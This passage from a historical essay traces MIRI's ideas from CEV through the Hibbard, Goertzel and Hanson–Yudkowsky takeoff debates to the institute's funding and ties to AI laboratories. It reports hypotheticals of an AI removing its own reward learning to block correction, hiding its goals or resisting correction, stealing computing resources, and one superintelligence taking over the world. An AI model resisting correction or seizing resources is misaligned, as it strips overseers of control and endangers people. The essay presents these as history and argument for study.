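3. It compares these predicted wishes and estimates how confident it can be in each one.
4. It acts where the wishes largely agree, and holds back where they conflict or where it can't predict them well.

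For example, a man might ask for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. An AI that follows his words gives him an empty box, while one that works out what he would ask for if he knew more gives him box B. A person who wants revenge but wishes he were more forgiving is a harder case, because the AI has to decide which wish to extend.

CEV keeps some of the 1990s hope that an AI would find out what is right on everyone's behalf. But the AI would look for the answer in human minds, whereas Yudkowsky had earlier expected it to look in the structure of the universe. The proposal also partly addresses the complaint that the plan of 2000 let engineers choose everyone's future. The engineers would choose only the procedure, and people with different politics would have less reason to fight over who built the AI. However, the engineers would still decide when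 to switch it on.

Nobody knew how to carry out the second step, and even if someone did, people's wishes might not converge. Wiser versions of humanity might also want things that actual people would find horrifying. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted result and veto it, though that person would bear an enormous responsibility. He regarded the proposal as unfinished, and warned readers that arguing about what the AI should do was more fun but less urgent than solving the technical problems.

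### Hibbard's trained-in love

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a different solution. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, he dates his *Super-intelligent Machines* to February 2001. He proposed to train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what it had learned into a more intelligent machine as its basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. He published a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003 and another of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal in December 2005.

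The institute's side had two objections, the first of which was about learning. A message to the SL4 list in December 2002, apparently by Yudkowsky, argued that a simple reinforcement system will freeze its goals as soon as it can modify itself. Suppose a robot has learned to value smiles, and its teachers plan to correct this next week by rewarding it for people's long-term welfare. The robot judges the plan by its current goals. It predicts that the correction would lead to fewer smiles, so it removes the part of itself that learns from rewards.

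The other objection is that the machine may learn something other than what its trainers intended. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggested that a superintelligence trained on pictures of smiling people might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. It compared this to a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Training examples cannot distinguish between two concepts that classify them all the same way, and a superintelligence could create situations in which those concepts differ.

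Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

Hibbard was right that it was unfair to expect a good recogniser to make a mistake as stupid as the smiley faces. But better recognition does not solve the problem, because the machine could also change the people. If it gave everyone a drug that made them helplessly happy, their happy faces, voices and body language would all be genuine. To rule this out, engineers would have to teach it which kinds of happiness people want.

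The two sides later moved closer. In 2012 Hibbard published a paper on preventing an AI from deluding itself to increase its reward, and a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. The Singularity Institute gave him its prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conference, and he became one of its research associates. They still disagreed about politics. Hibbard wanted the public to control AI democratically, and had complained in 2006 that the institute's conference had no speaker who favoured regulating AI without banning it.

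### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

In October 2010, Goertzel published a blog essay doubting the institute's central claim, which he called its "Scary Idea": that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably cause human extinction. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) had already set out an alternative ethics for AI based on joy, growth and respect for choice.

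He could not find a careful argument for this in the institute's publications, so he reconstructed one. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with nearly the right ones might still produce a terrible world. An AI could also improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it.

Goertzel objected that engineers would not pick a mind at random. They would design an AI, teach it among people, and watch how it developed. He thought people had probably survived many imperfect attempts to pass on their values, since each generation differs from its parents. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly, and expected researchers to learn more about AI ethics from experiments with childlike AGIs than from theory. He accepted that AGI was risky, but not that building it would probably lead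 to disaster.

The institute's supporters answered that the argument applies to any process that often misses a small target, including the work of an inexperienced designer, and not just to picking minds at random. In 2012 researchers at the institute published a fuller case, using evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people do not know their own values well enough to write them down. This is good evidence against programming values by hand, as Yudkowsky had once hoped to do. It is weaker evidence against Goertzel's proposal to teach them, since parents teach their children values without being able to write them down.

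Shane Legg, formerly of Webmind, had made a more practical objection in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought researchers who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things, and that someone else would build the first powerful AGI before they finished. He therefore wanted to make that first AGI as safe as possible. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness was not a module that people could add to a finished design. He also thought nobody could see what the problem required while keeping track of rivals and the time left. If Legg was right about the timing, though, a perfect solution might arrive too late to be used.

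### From building AI to stopping it

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It had sold the "Singularity" brand and now concentrated on mathematics.

One of MIRI's first research subjects was how an AI could keep its goals stable while modifying itself, which Yudkowsky had described in 2004 as relatively straightforward in theory. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also acts on proofs, so the first AI has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. If a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The first AI can trust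 a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the one before. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle and found only partial ways around it.

In 2016 MIRI's researchers produced a well-regarded method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. This was progress on how an ideal reasoner should think, but it was very different from the neural networks that other laboratories were building. In 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

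In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky had doubted that any law could delay AI for long. But in March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide and indefinite ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres. MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

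In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller, and Wikipedia's article on Yudkowsky names it as his best-known work. They argue that engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than by writing its goals, so it may end up with a goal that only coincided with good behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. They conclude that a superintelligence with slightly strange goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and that people would die as a result, with no chance for anyone to try again.

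This repeats the dispute with Hibbard, with a better example than the smiley faces. The evolutionary comparison shows that training can produce unintended desires. It is weaker evidence that training must produce fatal ones, because engineers can inspect an AI, explain what they want and try to correct it, and none of this happened in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such methods will work on weak systems but fail on one intelligent enough to hide its goals or resist correction. Their certainty therefore depends on how suddenly AI becomes that intelligent.

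In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, track advanced chips to check compliance, and ban research that could get around the limits. Existing AI services could continue.

### What survived

The movement kept many of its early beliefs after the reversal, which is partly why its conclusions changed so much. If superintelligence is possible, could arrive suddenly and will decide humanity's future, then anyone who stops expecting its goals to be good will see its arrival as the worst possible event instead of the best.

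| Belief in 2000 | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|
| People can create a superintelligence | Kept |
| An AI may improve too quickly for people to respond | Kept |
| The first superintelligence will decide humanity's future | Kept |
| A superintelligence will find the right goals | Dropped by 2003 |
| It is safer to build AI sooner | Reversed |
| The institute should build the AI itself | Dropped |
| Bans on dangerous technology do more harm than good | Dropped for superintelligence |
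| Human enhancement is too slow to matter | Now a reason to buy time |

The change on bans is the most surprising, because Yudkowsky used to argue that they leave a technology to rogue states. MIRI answers that training a frontier AI takes a huge number of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. This is a serious reply, but it holds only if his old view of hardware was wrong. In 2001 he thought he could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, which a treaty that tracks advanced chips would not have prevented.

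## The argument over sudden takeoff, 2005 to 2013

Every plan for a seed AI assumed that one small group could overtake the rest of the world before anyone could catch up. Otherwise the first superintelligence would be one of many, and its goals would not decide everyone's future. Robin Hanson doubted this assumption in 1998, and in 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks.

### Kurzweil's smooth curves

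In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil described a future in which no single project mattered much. Under his law of accelerating returns, people use each generation of technology to build the next. Any one kind of device eventually stops improving, but by then people have switched to another, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors. Overall progress therefore follows a smooth exponential curve. He expected exponential progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics at once. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. People would take part by adding artificial components to their brains.

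If progress follows Kurzweil's curves, thousands of companies advance together, their customers can buy the results, and governments have decades of warning. In a takeoff inside one program, by contrast, almost all the improvement happens in one place.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recalls a 2001 exchange with Kurzweil. He asked why Kurzweil's chart showed computers improving at the same rate even after a $1,000 machine had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep Moore's Law going. Yudkowsky thought this confused cause and effect, because engineers produce Moore's Law, so faster engineers should speed it up. In about 21 hours, a mind running a million times as fast as a person's would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death. Yudkowsky saw no reason it should still need 18 months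 to double the speed of a chip. This is a good objection to extending the old curve, but it doesn't show that one project would have all the fast engineers.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky held the 2008 debate on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. MIRI later published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was the two men's word for a hard takeoff.

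On 12 November 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, sometimes in a loop, as when better steel makes better lathes, which make better machinery for steelworks. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that improve each other exceptionally well. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success, and why anyone should find the same plan more believable when the tool was an AI.

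Hanson also cited a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He understood the possibilities of computers before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team. But the team never became radically more productive. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

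Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but does not improve the brain that does the inventing, so each round of improvement adds little to the next. An AI would be improving the system that does the inventing. This explains why Engelbart failed, but it does not refute Hanson's general point. If improving a mind also takes thousands of small insights, a secretive project has to find them all by itself.

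### Hanson's case from growth and trade

Hanson based his forecast on economic and biological history. He counted about four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. If the next transition resembled these, it would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to month, rather than about every 15 years as it did at the time.

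Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected dramatic change, but Hanson expected a whole economy to speed up together, probably one of uploads. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%.

Hanson's main reason was that people copy and trade innovations. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the first farmers and factory owners did not, and Hanson thought this was mostly because information had become harder to keep secret. Countries that are behind can also grow faster than the leaders, because importing knowledge is easier than discovering it. Yudkowsky himself later gave the example of China, whose economy was growing by about 8% a year when Australia's was growing by 3%.

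An AI that found a better algorithm might also earn more by selling it to many buyers than by keeping it to itself. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary business, but a project that expected to take over the world would have good reason to refuse to sell.

Yudkowsky answered that copying requires compatible designs. Human ancestors kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. Similarly, if AI projects used very different designs, an improvement to one might be useless to the others.

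He also distrusted forecasts based on past growth, because all the growth since humans first appeared had come from people with roughly the same brains. Everyone also seemed to choose different past events for comparison. Kurzweil used Moore's Law, Hanson used farming and industry, and one online critic used earlier predictions that a new world was coming, all of which had failed. Hanson himself put the chance that his series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

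### Yudkowsky's case from recursion and evolution

Yudkowsky argued that the processes that produce improvements had hardly changed throughout history. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People invented science and computers with brains much like those of the first farmers. There were rare exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution worked. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite all of its own code would be different, because it could improve the process that was improving it. He predicted that such an AI would either be unable to improve itself much or pass a threshold and take off. It would improve at a slow, steady rate only if its returns on self-improvement fell within a narrow range.

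He thought a single insight, meaning a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, might get a program past the threshold. Hanson held the opposite view, that progress comes mostly from many small discoveries.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that intelligence does not get much harder to improve as it increases was human evolution. The change from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only another 1.8 million. This happened even though natural selection is very slow. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yudkowsky expected intelligent designers to do much better.

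One reply is that humans benefited from an improvement that can happen only once. A chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it, but people can use language to pass theirs on. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore comes from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and an AI can't gain the same advantage by inventing language again. Yudkowsky answered that people might have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, since they need years to teach a skill that one AI could copy directly to another. His answer is plausible, but the fossil record shows only how well natural selection improved brains from outside, not how well a brain would improve itself.

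Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of invention mattered most, growth should have jumped when people invented writing and science. But writing did not cause farming, and Hanson doubted that scientific thinking alone had caused the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. In his example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better replaces the old kind, but the same supply of prey supports fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he should connect them to some other data.

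This was Hanson's most damaging criticism, because Yudkowsky was making a confident prediction from an untested theory. Yudkowsky admitted that until Hanson raised the subject, it had never occurred to him that his theory should make numerical predictions. He thought he could still use it to answer easy questions, such as whether growth was likely to fall within the narrow range that would permit a slow takeoff.

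### A growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement easier to examine. Let *I* be an AI's ability to improve AI, and suppose that this ability grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ᵃ

The number *k* sets the overall speed, and *a* determines how much an increase in ability speeds up further improvement. In this made-up example, ability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, so every row begins with growth of 10% a year.

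| Value of *a* | Ability after 10 years | After 19 years | After 19.9 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 | None, because it becomes infinite at 20 years |

When *a* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, in this case to about 3% a year by year 40. When *a* is exactly 1, it stays at 10%. When *a* is above 1, it rises until the equation reaches infinity on a particular date, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

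The value of *a* also determines how much a head start matters. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, but one starts a year earlier. 19.9 years after it started, the leader is 5% more capable than its rival if *a* is 0.5, 11% more capable if *a* is 1, and about 120 times as capable if *a* is 1.5.

A value of *a* above 1 still doesn't guarantee that a small project will win, because the rest of the world can improve AI too and starts with much more ability. If *a* is 1.5 and a project starts with ability of 0.01 instead of 1, it needs 200 years to take off instead of 20. With a much larger *k*, such as 10 per year, the project would need two years and could win. Yudkowsky had reason to expect a high *k* because a program can change its own code much faster than a society can train engineers and build factories. Hanson's argument about small insights is a reason to expect a low one.

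To find *a*, researchers would need to measure how fast an AI improves itself at two levels of ability, with the same computers and human help each time. If doubling the AI's ability makes it improve 1.4 times as fast, *a* is 0.5. If it improves twice as fast, *a* is 1, and if it improves 2.8 times as fast, *a* is 1.5. In 2008 no AI could do enough AI research for anyone to make this measurement.

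The answer also depends on how researchers measure ability, as computer chess shows. Exponentially more computing power produces only a steady rise in a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which looks like a sharply diminishing return. The same results look much better when measured by a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost, which grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points. Better methods also made a large difference. The program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on a computer performing 2.4 billion operations a second, while Yudkowsky put Deep Blue at about 2,700 with 11.8 billion. However, human programmers found those better methods, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well an AI would improve itself.

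### Limits and delays

Limited resources can stop growth at any value of *a*. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − *I*/*M*) sets a maximum ability *M*. If *M* is 2, the AI never becomes more than twice as capable as it was at first, but a limit of a million makes almost no difference until the AI is far ahead of everyone. Yudkowsky thought the physical limits were very distant, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A project might run out of computers much sooner, but he expected an AI to rent or steal more, or to make better use of those it had.

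Experiments impose a different kind of limit because they take time however fast the AI thinks. Suppose each improvement requires nine months of thinking and three months of laboratory work. An AI that thinks a million times faster still needs three months for each improvement, so it progresses only four times as fast.

Yudkowsky compared this to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow experiments could have the same effect as the delayed neutrons and give people time to react.

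He doubted that the delay would be long. Some laboratories already made proteins in as little as 72 hours from DNA sequences that customers emailed to them. An AI that could predict how proteins fold might use such a service to start building nanotechnology. He accepted that physicists and astronomers have to wait for their instruments, but pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that equipment is not what limits their progress. That is true while people do the thinking, but researchers who thought a thousand times faster might use the same equipment day and night and still have to wait for it.

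### The 2013 paper and a sceptic

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was Yudkowsky's attempt to restate the argument in economic terms. An AI can invest its thinking in making itself better at thinking, and the question is how large a return it gets. He described three possible answers:

- *Fizzle.* Each improvement is much harder than the last. People can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish little more than one, and they cost more than human workers.
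- *Combustion.* AIs gradually take over more of the world's work, and the whole economy speeds up. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- *Explosion.* One AI gets large returns quickly by rewriting its code or taking over more computers, and becomes superintelligent before it needs a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models of an economy of uploads left out the most important investments, because they allowed for more minds but not for better ones. He expected additional minds to help least, larger or faster minds to help more, and better-designed minds to help most. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he considered it negligible.

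Yudkowsky argued that numbers of people are a poor substitute for quality, citing a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and the world. More than 50,000 people took part against Kasparov, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several young chess stars advising them. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

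The logician Selmer Bringsjord rejected the intelligence explosion on theoretical grounds in 2012. By Yudkowsky's account, he counted a machine as improving itself only if it could turn itself into a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that solves problems no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time. An ordinary computer can't become one by rewriting its program. Yudkowsky replied that a machine doesn't need to become a hypercomputer to invent powerful technology. He was right, because a program that became a thousand times better at designing weapons would be dangerous even though it was still an ordinary program. Hanson's doubts were much harder to answer because they concerned how fast an AI would improve and who else would share the gains.

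Yudkowsky called the paper a more compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the 2008 debate. He invited economists to work on its open problems, and he wanted each side to write down its assumptions about returns so that others could check them against history. He conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and he had not produced such a model himself.

### What they agreed would count as evidence

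Early in the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky found some common ground. Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the others, Yudkowsky accepted all of them, and Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions. Applied to AI, the main ones give these tests:

| Question | Answer that favours one winner | Answer that favours many competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals find out how the leading AI works? | The leader keeps its methods secret | Information leaks quickly |
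| Can one AI use another's improvements? | The designs are too different | The designs follow shared standards |
| What makes an AI good? | A few crucial choices | Many small choices |
| Does the leader need other companies? | It can work alone | It needs suppliers, who share its gains |
| Does winning once make it easier to win again? | Yes, by a lot | Only slightly |

Yudkowsky also proposed "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this was a large part of why humans took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason for success to build on itself more for AIs than for teams of people with tools.

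## Conferences, backers and influence on AI laboratories, 2005 to 2026

In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to wealthy people interested in technology. Over the next eight years it gained a rich patron, an annual conference and a popular website. Some of the conference's speakers later started AI companies far larger than anything in the plan of 2000.

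### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. MIRI's page about the conference, *Singularity Summit*, names the founders as the institute, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal. *Singularity Summit 2008*, an announcement for a later conference, lists Tyler Emerson, who was the institute's executive director, instead of the institute.

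Stanford also had a large part in the summit. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent the Extropians' list a joint press release from the institute and the university's Symbolic Systems Program. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the institute the main force behind the conference, Emerson wrote to say that it was a Stanford event. The movement had good reason to emphasise the university's role, because it had previously operated through mailing lists.

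The Singularity Summit was free to attend in 2006. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, michaelroyames (2006) listed the hall's capacity, not its attendance, as about 1,800. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that tickets in 2007 cost only $50 because the institute wanted a large audience. By October 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended in New York that year, and the institute claimed more than 900 for 2011 in an appeal to donors, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011).

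The speakers included many people from the earlier debates, such as Vinge, Drexler, More, Hanson, Goertzel, Voss and Hall, as well as critics. The environmentalist Bill McKibben spoke in 2006 on "Being good enough", and in 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event". By 2012 many of the talks had little to do with superintelligence. Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence, Linda Avey about personal genomics and Carl Zimmer about viruses.

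This variety attracted a wider audience but blurred the institute's message. Yudkowsky gave a talk in 2007 on the three schools of thought about the Singularity, but the science journalist John Horgan, who interviewed him the following year, assumed he was a disciple of Kurzweil. In a later interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky listed his disagreements with Kurzweil. He did not think anyone could predict the date of AI from Moore's Law, or that people merging with machines would produce the first superhuman minds. He also rejected the claim that the future would be wonderful by default. By then he had stopped using the word "Singularity".

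In 2008, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who started the X Prize competitions, founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in California. Its name used "Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense. It mostly gave short courses on fast-improving technologies to entrepreneurs and executives, and it had no plan to build a seed AI. In December 2012 it bought the Summit from the institute. Timelines reports that some supporters welcomed the sale because it let the institute concentrate on safety, while others feared that the conference would lose its focus on the long-term future.

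### Thiel's money

Between December 2005 and February 2006, Thiel led a fundraising drive that matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisors before the drive ended. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, found that he gave another $125,000 in 2007. Two other donors, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, gave $123,000 and $75,000 that year, and the three gifts made up most of the institute's donations. The author had expected many small donors and was surprised by how much the institute relied on a few large ones.

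The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. The 2010 Summit was the first to make a profit and add to the institute's funds. In 2009 the institute received about $432,000 in gifts, but a former contractor stole $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. That is about a tenth of the $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Thiel's money mattered because it came early. His 2007 gift alone was more than the $100,000 that Yudkowsky had wanted in 2000 to start the project.

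Open Philanthropy was a reluctant backer at first. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute in 2012, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy granted it $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research".

Thiel and the institute may have had different aims. Cato Unbound's short biography *Peter Thiel* describes the institute as an organisation that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", although Yudkowsky had concluded years earlier that an AI built in a hurry could kill everyone. The description may only reflect an editor's misunderstanding, but Thiel's speech at the 2009 Summit also suggests a difference. According to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, he said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

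In December 2010 he also invited wealthy people to an evening of "Breakthrough Philanthropy" for eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, Singularity University, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus, the main transhumanist association. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports that he offered to match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that about 200 people came, so the offer could have cost Thiel up to $1.6 million.

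### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 to discuss common errors in human thinking, and Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts. His essays from the two sites, known as the Sequences, cover probability, evidence, psychology and AI. They became shared reading for a new group who called themselves rationalists.

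Yudkowsky had a practical reason for choosing rationality as his subject. As early as April 2003, he told the SL4 list that the institute needed very good programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. The plan worked better for attracting researchers than programmers. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute through LessWrong.

He reached more people with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through the story. At least four of the institute's major donors that year had also first encountered the institute through it.

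LessWrong reversed the policy of the 1999 Singularitarian list, which had admitted only approved members and banned philosophy. Anyone could read the site, and much of what they read there was philosophy. This made it much more effective at drawing people into the movement, but many of them preferred discussing superintelligence to building it.

### Links to today's laboratories

Writers often trace DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic back to this movement. A founder could speak at a Summit or take an investor's money without sharing the beliefs of the organisers or the investor, so the table grades the evidence on each point separately for five founders. "Funded" means they or their companies received money from the movement's main backers.

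| Founder | Present | Persuaded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | Certain | Yes, by his own account, but mostly by Kurzweil | Certain |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Certain | Little evidence | Certain |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Some contact | Yes, by his own account | Certain, with many other backers |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Some contact | Unclear | Certain |
| Chris Olah, Anthropic | Certain | Little evidence | Certain |

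Legg had the longest connection. Before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he had worked for both Goertzel and Voss, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AI in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century". Although he shared the movement's forecast and its fear, his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky showed that he did not share the institute's strategy.

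At the August 2010 Summit, Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning. He could not have learned this approach from Yudkowsky, who told Horgan he expected the first strong AIs to draw no more on neuroscience than the first aeroplanes drew on the shape of birds.

Hassabis nevertheless reached his first big investor, Thiel, through the Summit. *Book Review*, a blogger's account of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg took Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis told *The New York Times*, in a report summarised by Business Insider, that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew Thiel loved chess. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths, and Thiel invited DeepMind's founders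 back the next day.

*DeepMind and Google* reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The *Times* puts his investment at about $2.25 million, nearly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. So Thiel supplied about 70% of DeepMind's initial money, and he put more into the company than his foundation has ever given to MIRI. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, says that Thiel liked the investment partly because so few people agreed with it, and that by late 2012 he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest in again. Google bought the company in January 2014.

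Demis Hassabis's meeting with Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit is the best-documented case of the movement's influence on a laboratory. Few investors in 2010 would have paid for research on general intelligence, and the institute could introduce its guests to Thiel, who was one of them. The case does not show that DeepMind would have failed without the Summit, because Hassabis had prepared for a year and might have found another way to meet him.

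The evidence of influence on OpenAI concerns ideas more than introductions. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and his next post thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, and Dario Amodei for reading drafts. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Yudkowsky had used this kind of argument in 2000 to justify hurrying, and had rejected it by 2008.

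In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". This is a founder's direct statement, but he made it seven years after OpenAI's founding, about a man who wanted AI development to stop, and he may have been teasing him. The posts and the email of 2015 are better evidence, and they show that Altman had absorbed the movement's warnings and drawn the opposite conclusion from MIRI's. Thiel was also among the backers who together pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at its launch, and Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017.

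There is less evidence about Anthropic. Timelines records that Dario Amodei took part in a 2011 phone call at the start of a discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. This shows that Amodei knew about the institute ten years before he co-founded Anthropic, but not that he agreed with it, and Karnofsky himself remained critical. Chris Olah, another co-founder, spoke on a panel at the 2012 Summit as a Thiel Fellow, one of the young people whom Thiel paid to pursue projects outside university, but this is little evidence of what he believed.

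Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing, has given MIRI about $1.6 million. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Anthropic's founders have been less willing than Altman to acknowledge the influence of any movement. In 2025, when *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and co-founder, about effective altruism, she replied, "I don't identify with that terminology."

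### Is it all one movement?

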